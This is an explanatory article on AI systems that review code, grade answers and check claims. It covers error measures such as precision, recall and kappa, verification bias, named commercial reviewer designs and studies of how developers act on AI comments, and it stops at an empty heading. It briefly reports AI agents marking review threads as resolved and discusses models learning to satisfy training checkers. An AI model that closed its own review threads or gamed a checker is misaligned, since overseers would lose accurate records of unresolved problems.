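# AI systems as reviewers of code, answers and factual claims: how they are used, how they fail, and who checks them

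## What is an AI reviewer, and how are its errors counted?

An AI reviewer is an AI system that judges the work of a person or another program. An AI code reviewer reads a proposed code change and reports problems in it. An AI grader scores or ranks answers to questions; researchers usually call it an "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. An AI claim checker decides whether evidence supports or contradicts a factual statement. Each kind of reviewer has its own tools and research literature.

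In most current systems, the reviewer is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives (the prompt). This ability is enough for it to answer questions, follow instructions and write code.

A programmer at an online shop, for example, rewrites the function that applies discount codes and opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the project. An AI code reviewer comments beside one of her lines that two codes used together can push the total below zero. The shop also runs a chatbot, and every night an AI grader reads the day's conversations and scores each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the returns policy. Claim checking more often starts with a reader, who sees a claim in an article, such as that rents in a city have doubled in ten years, and asks a tool whether the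 data support it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check such articles, nine of the 22 participants used the AI tool first and then confirmed the result by hand.

### From material to action

All of these systems follow roughly the same steps. The system receives material and gathers context, a model judges the material, a filter removes some of the model's output, and a person or program acts on the rest.

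*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as code reviewers, formally defines the task of reviewing code. The input is the diff (the lines that a pull request adds and removes), with optional context such as the project's conventions and the surrounding files. The output is a set of findings, which are the individual problems the reviewer reports. In this paper, each finding has a file name, a range of lines, a type such as "security" or "performance", a severity from low to critical, and a description. A grader receives a question with one or more answers, and its context is a marking scheme, perhaps with a reference answer. A claim checker starts with only a sentence and usually has to find the context itself by searching the web or querying a database, so many errors can occur before the model judges the claim.

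The filter may be a confidence threshold, a second call to a model, or a rule that drops comments about style. The remaining comments go to the programmer, who fixes the problem or dismisses the comment, or to a script that blocks the merge. If no comments remain, the result is a clean verdict, a review that reports no problems. A clean verdict often has larger consequences than a reported problem, because everyone then moves on to other work.

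A verdict can also be correct but misleading. For research results, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool reports. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs, can correctly report that a formal statement follows from the axioms even though that statement differs from the theorem in the paper. An AI that keeps revising its formal translation until Lean accepts it may end up replacing the author's argument. The same kind of mismatch occurs when a claim checker fetches rent figures for the wrong city.

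### False alarms, misses and reference labels

A false alarm is a reported problem that is not real. A miss is a real problem the reviewer does not report. Counting either one requires a reference label, the answer a test treats as correct, such as an expert's mark, a known defect or a published fact-check.

Two ratios do most of the work from here on.

- Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. False alarms lower it.
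- Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Misses lower it.

A reviewer can buy one with the other. If it comments on everything, it will catch most defects and bury them in noise; if it speaks up only when it is nearly certain, its few comments will be good and most defects will get past it. For this reason papers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

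The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which calls the trade-off between precision and recall the central tension in automated code review, measured the coding agent Codex at 28% precision and 5% recall. An ordinary average would be 16.5%, but the formula above gives about 8.5%. Plain F1 gives a missed security hole the same weight as a missed naming error, so *Bigger Isn't Always Better* adds a version that weights critical findings at 4, high-severity ones at 2, medium ones at 1 and low ones at 0.5.

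These ratios can be no more accurate than the labels used to calculate them. *OpenCodeReview* counts a comment as correct when it matches one of 1,505 reference comments, so a valid comment missing from that set would presumably count against the tool. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses pull requests that each introduced one known defect, and checks only whether a reviewer found that defect. This gives a much cleaner measure of recall. Because the pull requests may contain other, unlabeled defects, *CR-Bench-v2* puts any other sensible comments in a separate category rather than counting them as false alarms.

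The error count can also depend heavily on how strictly candidate errors are judged. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in medical notes by AI scribes, software that drafts the note of a consultation. One category of candidate error was text under the wrong heading. A panel told to refute each candidate if the note was at all defensible confirmed 4.3% of these, while a lenient reviewer judging the same sample confirmed 88.5%. Misplaced text is worth fixing but easy to defend, so both figures are reasonable measures of slightly different things. A wrong dose leaves less room for argument because the number in the note is either right or wrong.

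### A worked example with 1,000 code changes

In a hypothetical example, a company reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a serious defect. Its AI code reviewer flags one third of the defective changes and 5% of the sound ones. Only the one third is based on real data. It is about what the best systems reached in the test by Pereira and colleagues, which ran reviewers built on GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two smaller models over 174 pull requests.

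| | Flagged | Clean verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 33 + 45 = 78 changes, and 33 of those are defective, so precision is 42%. Recall is 33% and F1 is 37%. A flag is quite informative because it raises the chance of a serious defect from 10% to 42%. A clean verdict is less informative because 67 of the 922 clean verdicts are wrong, so it lowers the chance only from 10% to about 7.3%.

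If the company tunes the reviewer until it raises no false alarms, and nothing else changes, precision rises to 100%. Clean verdicts rise to 967, of which 67, or 6.9%, are still wrong. The programmers would notice a big improvement, but a clean verdict would be barely more reliable than before. Doubling recall to two thirds, with the original number of false alarms, would reduce the share of clean verdicts that are wrong to about 3.7%.

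Precision also depends on the share of changes that are defective. If only 10 changes in 1,000 were defective, the same reviewer would still raise about 50 false alarms but catch only about three defects, so its precision would be about 6%. Its recall would not change. A precision figure from one project therefore does not carry over to another where defects are rarer, even with the same tool.

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) use the term Predictive Value of Pass for the probability that a piece of work is reliable, given that it passed the check. Someone who receives a passing verdict wants to know this probability. In the example it is 855/922, or about 93%, which is only slightly higher than the 90% of changes that were sound to begin with.

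In one model, a checker has time to examine only a few of the claims in a text, but judges those correctly. Half of the texts are fully reliable, and each of the others contains two false or unsupported claims. If the checker examines five claims out of ten, an unreliable text passes 22% of the time, and a text that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If the text has 80 claims, with the same two errors and five checks, an unreliable text passes 88% of the time. A text that passes then has a 53% chance of being reliable, hardly better than the 50% chance before the check. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the checker would have to examine 40 of the 80 claims. The texts are artificial, assembled from labelled claims with errors placed at random, and a real AI claim checker would also misjudge some of the claims it examined.

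### Agreement beyond chance

A grader marks every answer, so the obvious test is how often its marks match an expert's. This percentage can be high even if the grader ignores the answers. If 90% of the answers in a batch are right, a grader that always outputs "right" agrees with the expert 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

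kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each assigned marks at random in their own overall proportions. The experts mark 90% of answers right and the lazy grader marks 100% right, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This equals their actual agreement, so the numerator is zero and so is kappa. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The invented code reviewer agrees with the truth on 888 of 1,000 changes, slightly fewer than a reviewer that never flags anything (900 of 1,000). Its kappa is still about 0.31 because it has some ability to tell defective changes from sound ones.

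Two published results with nearly the same raw agreement show how much correcting for chance can matter. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI graders in March and April 2026. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one answer in each labeled as better, GPT-5.4 matched the label 94.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.879. Guessing would match the label about half the time, so GPT-5.4's agreement was far above chance. McHugh's 2012 guide to kappa for medical researchers cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal laboratory samples in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. By the formula, chance agreement there must have been about 87%.

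Chance agreement may not fully explain every such gap. On another test, MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report that a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement of about one third. But with those figures, the formula gives a kappa of 0.78. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the 85% excludes comparisons that humans scored as ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

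A more basic criticism of kappa is that it computes chance agreement as if raters guessed independently on every item, which trained experts don't do. McHugh thinks kappa may therefore lower the estimate of agreement too far, and advises researchers to report both kappa and percent agreement.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares AI graders against the level of agreement between humans, a kappa of 0.801, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, a kappa of 1. The result can also depend on which experts the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

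### The verification gap

At the company with 1,000 code changes, programmers open the 78 flags, fix 33 defects and dismiss the other 45 comments. A dashboard shows that they accepted 42% of the findings. Nobody opens the 922 changes that the reviewer did not flag, so the 67 defects in them never appear on the dashboard. Recall computed from the company's own records would be 100%, because the only defects on record are those the reviewer flagged.

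The verification gap is the difference between the trust that people place in a reviewer's verdicts and the evidence that anyone has collected about how often those verdicts are wrong. (Sonar, a company that sells code verification, uses the phrase differently. In its survey of more than 1,100 developers, which LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct and only 48% said they always checked it before committing. That is a gap between what developers believe and what they do.)

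The gap arises because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm wastes the time of a programmer, who dismisses it and so leaves a record. A miss usually goes unnoticed at first. It may surface months later as a crash or a complaint, and even then someone has to trace the fault back to the review that missed it. For their test, Pereira and colleagues traced known bugs back through the version history to the pull requests that had introduced them. One of the systems they tested was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google whose underlying model is not public. Language models acting as judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that tracked only the usefulness of comments would have had good reason to think it was working well.

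*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes a statistic on human review for not showing how thorough the review was, what defects it missed or whether the human changed any verdict.

Medical researchers have for decades called this problem verification bias. Doctors order biopsies for patients who screen positive but usually not for those who screen negative, so the false negatives go uncounted. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, notes that dropping the unverified patients from the calculation makes sensitivity, the medical name for recall, look too high.

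*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 hypothetical patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But one in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans has the disease, and at that rate the scan would miss 50 cases among all 400. Extending the biopsy results to all 100 abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 detected cases, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

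Even the corrected figure depends on a few people. If there had been one missed case among the 40 biopsies instead of two, it would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a real study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. None of the verified patients was a false negative, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

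## How do AI code reviewers work?

An AI code reviewer is mostly ordinary software. Scripts fetch the code, run other checking tools and post comments, while one or more language models look for problems. Designs differ mainly in how much of the project the models can read and how many of the possible problems they find are filtered out before a programmer sees the rest.

### One pull request from start to finish

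When the programmer at the online shop opens her pull request for the discount function, GitHub, which hosts the shop's code, notifies the reviewer. OpenAI's guide *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to build a small reviewer from the coding agent Codex. A review starts whenever someone opens or reopens a pull request, adds commits to it or marks it as ready. A script copies the project onto a temporary machine and puts the diff into the prompt, with five unchanged lines around each change. Codex can also read the other files but cannot change them.

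Many systems next run linters, which apply fixed rules to source code without executing it, and security scanners, which look for known dangerous patterns such as a password in the code. These tools need little computing power and give the same answer every time. They would probably not flag the discount function, since it is valid code that does the wrong thing.

The model then searches for problems. Under the prompt in OpenAI's guide, it should report only problems that the pull request introduces and that the author can act on, and it should avoid trivial comments. It must give each finding a description, a location, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also gives an overall verdict on whether the change is correct. In the shop's case, the model might follow the discount function into the checkout code and notice that nothing there rejects a negative total.

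A second pass tries to disprove each possible bug. Here it would look for a later check that stops the total at zero, and drop the finding if there is one. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes an example from GitHub, which sells an AI code reviewer as part of its Copilot service. One reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a separate file already handled missing products, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning. Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, uses a vote instead. Four reviewers read the change independently, and Copilot publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same issue. A real bug that only one reviewer noticed can therefore be left out. Both methods reduce false alarms, but they can't catch a bug that every reviewer missed.

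The system merges duplicate findings and ranks what is left. Anthropic's reviewer uses three labels: "important" for a bug that the author should fix before merging, "nit" for a minor issue, and "pre-existing" for a bug that predates the pull request. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings of priority 0 or 1, according to OpenAI. If Codex posts nothing, it may still have found less serious problems and filtered them out.

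The remaining findings appear as comments beside the relevant lines. According to OpenAI, a programmer can reply "@codex fix it" to a comment from Codex to start a new task in which Codex changes the code.

A person or an automated rule must then decide whether to merge the code. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its reviewer, says that every review ends with a neutral status on GitHub, which never blocks a merge. A team that wants a stricter rule can write a script that blocks merges based on the number of important findings. Anthropic also describes a setup in which GitHub still requires approval from a person responsible for the code being changed. OpenAI's product likewise leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals.

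*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an internal reviewer that approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. OpenAI may have done something similar, judging by Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a digest entry for an article in The New Stack with that headline.

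The absence of comments can also mean that no review took place. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges* warned that some users might not receive automated reviews because of a disruption at GitHub. When Anthropic's reviewer crashes or times out, the status is still neutral and the system does not retry automatically. The status title reports the error, but a programmer who looks only for comments could easily mistake the failed review for a clean one.

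### Three designs

#### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer can search all the files in a project's repository and run code, so it can test suspected bugs as well as reason about them. The same underlying model also writes code, which raises the question of whether it overlooks its own mistakes.

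OpenAI argues for this kind of reviewer partly because one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong, whereas writing a correct change can require a long search through possible solutions. To study this, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find them again. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms. Limiting computation reduced recall more on code that Codex had written than on code written by people.

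The result is encouraging about cost, but a form of verification bias makes it weak evidence about total recall. The test included only problems that an AI reviewer had already caught, so it could not count defects that both generations of the reviewer miss.

OpenAI has since added ways to tailor the reviewer to a particular project. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) explains how teams can write rules in a file called AGENTS.md, for instance that customer data must stay out of logs. In OpenAI's own test, reviewers with such rules reported 98% of the required findings, against 58.3% for the baseline. These findings were violations of known rules, so the test measured how well the reviewer applies written guidance, not whether it catches bugs that no rule covers. Srikanth also found that broad rules easily created noise, but gives no rate of false alarms. By November 2026,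 OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* listed a separate security review that users can request alongside the ordinary one.

#### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic released its code reviewer in March 2026 as a research preview for business customers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) that search for bugs in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A verification step then checks the possible bugs against the code's behavior, and the system removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Large changes get more agents than small ones. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The system never approves a pull request.

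In one case inside Anthropic, the agents caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken logins for a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem themselves. In another case, the agents found an older bug in code next to a change in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. The bug wiped a cache of encryption keys on every synchronization. Both cases show what the design can do, but the company chose them for a launch, so they are probably better than typical results.

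Anthropic also reported that its AI reviewer flagged issues in 84% of its pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per pull request. For those with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The difference is about what one would expect, since larger changes have more places for bugs. These figures don't measure how many bugs remained.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that early commenters asked whether the price and the wait would suit teams with many pull requests. The researcher Nir Zabari also complained that Anthropic had not explained what each agent focuses on.

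By August 2026 the product was still a research preview, with the same price and average time. Teams could now add a REVIEW.md file to a project, whose contents every agent received as its highest-priority instructions. The file could redefine which problems counted as important, limit the number of nits, or require the agent to cite a line of code for every claim about behavior. A July update made each review request start only one review. Previously, a request also triggered another review after every later change to the pull request. A related command for reviewing code on the programmer's own machine had an effort setting. Lower levels reported only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels covered more but could include doubtful ones.

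#### CodeRabbit

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system built by CodeRabbit, a company that specializes in AI code review, gathers context before the main model begins. The system builds a code graph, a map of which parts of a project depend on which others. For the discount function, this graph would lead to every file that calls the function. The system adds the results of more than 25 linters and security scanners, related issues from the team's task tracker, and "learnings", preferences stored from developers' earlier feedback. It can also search the web, for example for a software library's documentation.

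This is too much material to give a model unsorted. According to The AI Engineer's newsletter article *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*, cheap models first condense it, reducing a 4,000-line file to the few functions that matter for the change. A stronger model then divides the review into specific jobs, such as finding where the program uses a changed function, and writes shell commands to carry them out. Finally, a separate model scores each finding and drops those it cannot support with the gathered context.

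CodeRabbit has kept expanding the system. In *Explainable reviews*, Xu (2026) counted more than 40 linters and scanners in May, and CodeRabbit's *The System Behind Every Review Comment* reported more than 50 by November. Xu also describes verification agents that compare each possible comment with the team's guidelines and preferences. Presumably these agents can drop a comment that is true if it is the kind the team dislikes. A new interface, Change Stack, guides human reviewers through a pull request in a sensible order. CodeRabbit's reviews also now leave out changes that only reformat or move code.

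CodeRabbit also tests new models as they appear. Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labeled bugs in the company's own evaluation, a modest gain for a much-publicized model.

### Why the changed lines are not enough

A reviewer that sees only the diff can miss a defect when the code that will break is in another file, or raise a false alarm when the code that prevents the problem is in another file. Copilot's warning about missing products was a false alarm of the second kind, which the second reviewer discovered by opening the other file.

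Srikanth gives an example of a bug that a reviewer could miss. Codex sends an internal notification whose name ends in "completed", and another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud, listens for it. If a programmer changed the ending to "done", the program would still compile and the one-line diff would look like tidying up, but Codex Cloud would stop receiving the notification.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 reviewing code from the diff alone with GPT-5 that could also access the repository and run code. People judged the comments each made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With the additional access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A stricter or looser threshold for commenting would have improved one of these and worsened the other. More information can improve both because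 the reviewer can check what it would otherwise have to guess.

OpenAI reports only the combined effect of reading the repository and running code, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this gain. Cloudflare's experience also suggests a gain, but it is even harder to interpret because the prompt, the tools and the division of labor all changed at once. Cloudflare first put a diff into a hastily written prompt, and the model reported nonexistent syntax errors and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare then switched to up to seven specialized reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates and reassesses severity.

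A reviewer with access to the repository takes longer and still lacks some information. Trębacz (2025) notes in a talk that the reviewer often cannot see what the developer intended or the full environment in which the program will run. Files such as AGENTS.md supply some of this information, but someone has to know it and write it down first.

### When is a comment worth posting?

A more capable reviewer still has to leave out some of what it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues want each finding to be worth more to the programmer than it costs, and express this value as:

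P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is real, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is what the bug would have cost if nobody had caught it. The cost of checking counts either way, because the programmer has to read the comment before she knows whether it is right. A comment is worth posting if the total is above zero.

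Suppose catching a typical bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. Posting a finding with a 50% chance of being real then saves an average of 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. If a false alarm wastes 60 minutes instead, perhaps because programmers have begun to ignore the tool, the average saving is 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it.

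The table applies this to 100 invented candidate findings, 43 of which are real.

| Candidates | Chance that each is real | Real bugs | Value of each comment if a false alarm costs 20 minutes | Value of each comment if a false alarm costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | +42 | +38 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | +10 | −10 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | −14 | −46 |

With the lower penalty for false alarms, the reviewer posts the first 50 candidates. Of these, 33 are real bugs, so precision is 66%, and the reviewer discards 10 other real bugs it found. With the higher penalty, it posts only 20 comments. Precision rises to 90%, but the reviewer discards 25 of the 43 real bugs it found.

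Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers trust, because people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. This seems right as far as it goes, since a reviewer finds no problems once everyone has switched it off. Users can shift the balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible.

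The formula does not always favor silence, however. Rearranging it shows that a comment is worth posting when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

With the time-consuming false alarms, the threshold for a bug that would waste 60 minutes is 70/120, or 58%. For a bug that would waste 100 hours, it is 70/6,060, or about 1.2%, so a reviewer that followed the formula would post even a faint suspicion of a disastrous bug. A typo that would waste two minutes is not worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes 10 minutes. A single confidence threshold for every kind of finding would get both cases wrong.

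The inputs are also hard to measure. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of close study that Codex was right. A less patient programmer would have dismissed those comments, and the records would have counted real bugs as false alarms. A designer who relied on those records would set the threshold too high.

The formula also scores each comment separately, and has no term for what people conclude when there are no comments. If programmers treat silence as a sign that the code is safe, each real bug the filter discards may do more damage than before, because nobody else looks for it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz says OpenAI had already begun to see it among users. They also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which would be good evidence against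 this worry, but they give no numbers.

### Why OpenAI trains with a different checker

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code. The model produces a change, a checker grades it, and training makes behavior that earns high grades more likely. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the training checker needs a different design from the one in the product, although using the same checker for both would be simpler.

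During training, no programmer has to read the checker's objections, so false alarms do less harm and catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. In the example above, if checking took no time and a false alarm wasted only 5 minutes, the threshold for reporting a 60-minute bug would fall to 5/65, or about 8%. All 100 candidates would then be worth reporting, including the 50 that are probably wrong.

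The training checker can also receive extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions precisely. A reviewer in the product often has only an incomplete description of what the programmer wanted. If it were as strict as the training checker, it would flag many of the programmer's deliberate choices.

False alarms in training may also lead a model to write overly cautious or stylized code, as it learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker. Trębacz and colleagues worry that this would frustrate users, so they train the reviewer as a separate task and monitor how well it grades code from Codex itself. Their argument is plausible, but they report no experiment that compares one shared checker with two separate ones.

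### Scale and cost

As of October 2025, the Codex reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. OpenAI's own weekly volume of pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, according to Srikanth. CodeRabbit had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026, according to Lin and colleagues, and Xu put its customers at more than 17,000 in May. CodeRabbit's figures are for installations and customers rather than reviews, so they are hard to compare with OpenAI's.

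GitHub supplied a later figure. Its experiments with two tiers of Copilot's reviewer covered 1.4 million pull requests, as Help Net Security reported in December 2026. This is a total for the experiments, so the daily volume could be far higher or lower than that of Codex. The same report gives unusually detailed costs:

| Copilot tier | Reviewers | Filter | Median cost | Median time | Estimated share of issues caught |
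|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | $0.19 | About 4 minutes | 57% |
| Balanced | 3 | Additional AI reviewer | $1.18 | About 4 minutes | 61% |
| Max | 8 | Additional AI reviewer | $7.90 | 12 minutes | 67% |

Max costs nearly seven times as much as Balanced and catches six more issues in every hundred, by GitHub's own estimate. The extra $6.72 may not be worth it for a discount function, but it probably is for code that handles logins or payments. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a final pass before the merge. The choice of models matters as well as the number of reviewers. On GitHub's benchmark of 219 proposed changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3%.

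At Anthropic's prices, a team with 1,000 pull requests a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 to have each one reviewed once. Anthropic charges for every review, so the team would pay more if it asked for a new one after each push (an upload of new changes). CodeRabbit charges a flat price per user, according to The AI Engineer, and posts its first comment after one to five minutes. Because the price is flat, CodeRabbit itself pays for a longer search, so it has a reason to send each job to the cheapest model that can do it well enough.

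## What do developers do with AI review comments?

Field studies of AI code reviewers report that developers act on anywhere from about 1% to 73% of comments. Some of this spread reflects real differences between tools, and the earliest tools did badly. Much of the rest depends on what the researchers counted as acting on a comment and which comments they left out.

### Replies to CodeRabbit

Programmers can reply to the comments CodeRabbit leaves on their code. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 comments that had received replies, from 239 open-source projects, covering the two years from the tool's release in September 2023. They read 297 of the exchanges to develop categories, then had GPT-5.1 label the rest. On the exchanges they had read, the model's labels agreed with theirs with a kappa of 0.74.

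Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, usually by replying that they had changed the code or would do so in another pull request. Another 7.3% started a discussion between people. Developers rejected the remaining 56.3%, for these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of all answered comments |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| The author chose this design on purpose | 23.7% | 13.3% |
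| The author prefers another style | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| Outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Already fixed or reported | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Lin and colleagues classify false alarms, out-of-scope comments and repeated comments as "invalid". These make up 58% of the comments that developers rejected and about a third of all the comments they answered.

In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the loop would stop because the server decides whether there is another page. In another case, CodeRabbit correctly pointed out that a function that fetches data lacked error handling, but the comment was no use to the developer, who replied that the project was still a prototype and didn't need it.

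Lin and colleagues attribute 43.4% of the false alarms to the reviewer misreading the code under review, and 43.0% to it misunderstanding how the system as a whole was meant to behave. They attribute only 10.3% to code in other files that the reviewer had not seen. Designers put a lot of effort into showing reviewers the rest of the project, but access to more files would probably not prevent most of these false alarms.

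Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, or 12.5 points over the whole period. Over time, a smaller share of rejections were due to invalid comments and a larger share were due to deliberate design choices, so the tool seems to have improved faster at reading code than at inferring what developers intended. The data end in September 2025, and several generations of models have been released since, so the acceptance rate could well be higher now.

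The labelling rules also favour rejection, because GPT-5.1 had to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed to act or called in another person by name. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain its comment would presumably be counted as rejecting it.

### What happened to the code

Researchers can also look at later versions of the code instead of the replies. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, did this for AI reviewers that projects can add to GitHub. They started with 16 tools and found enough usable comments for four. Language models then judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion and whether the merged code followed it.

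Developers addressed 0.9% of the comments from the worst tool and 19.2% from the best, compared with 60% of human comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on particular lines did better than tools that commented on a whole file. About 40% of the comments from the most popular tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview, contained no specific suggestion. Some only summarized the change, and others gave vague advice, such as to test it thoroughly. Many of these tools ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the figures are best read as describing early AI code review.

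In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied newer tools on a larger scale, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Among suggestions that included replacement code a developer could apply directly, developers adopted 16.6% of those from AI and 56.5% of those from humans. The test for adoption was strict. A later commit had to change the same line and make it more like the suggested code than the original, the change had to survive later commits, and the pull request had to be merged.

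Developers adopted a smaller share of the AI reviewers' suggestions, but about as many in total. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673, so developers adopted roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Somebody also had to read or ignore the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions. The AI reviewers wrote much more, averaging 29.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code they reviewed, compared with 4.1 for people reviewing human-written code.

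Zhong and colleagues then examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had answered. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently. These cases lower the AI reviewer's adoption rate even though it had found a real problem. In a few cases the developer claimed to have fixed the problem, but no commit followed.

The gap between AI and human comments was much smaller at Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which the company's own AI reviewer, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, posted more than 54,000 comments across over 1,900 repositories. A comment counted as successful if developers changed the lines it referred to and resolved the issue in the next commit. This happened for 38.70% of AI comments and 44.45% of human ones.

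Both percentages come from a single week in July 2025, although the deployment lasted a year. A filter also raised RovoDev's score. Atlassian trained a small model on over 50,000 earlier comments to predict which ones would lead to a code change, and RovoDev posts only the comments that pass. The human reviewers' comments were not filtered this way. Filtering is a sensible way to avoid wasting engineers' time, but it means Atlassian optimized the reviewer for roughly the quantity it then measured.

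### Threads marked as resolved

On GitHub, people working on a project can mark a comment thread as resolved, and the highest figures come from counting how often they do. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. The share marked as resolved was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

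These numbers are not a fair way to rank the three tools, because the tools comment on different things. Nearly 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, where the code does the wrong thing. For Copilot the figure was 18%, and a larger share concerned documentation. A developer can fix a sentence of documentation in seconds, but a suspected defect may take an hour to investigate and turn out not to be real.

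Marking a thread as resolved also means only that someone considers it finished. A developer can resolve a thread after fixing the bug or after dismissing the comment as nonsense. In roughly 1,600 threads, an AI agent marked the thread as resolved. Developers also accept feedback without resolving the thread, as they did in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. The researchers therefore call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness.

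### What the companies report

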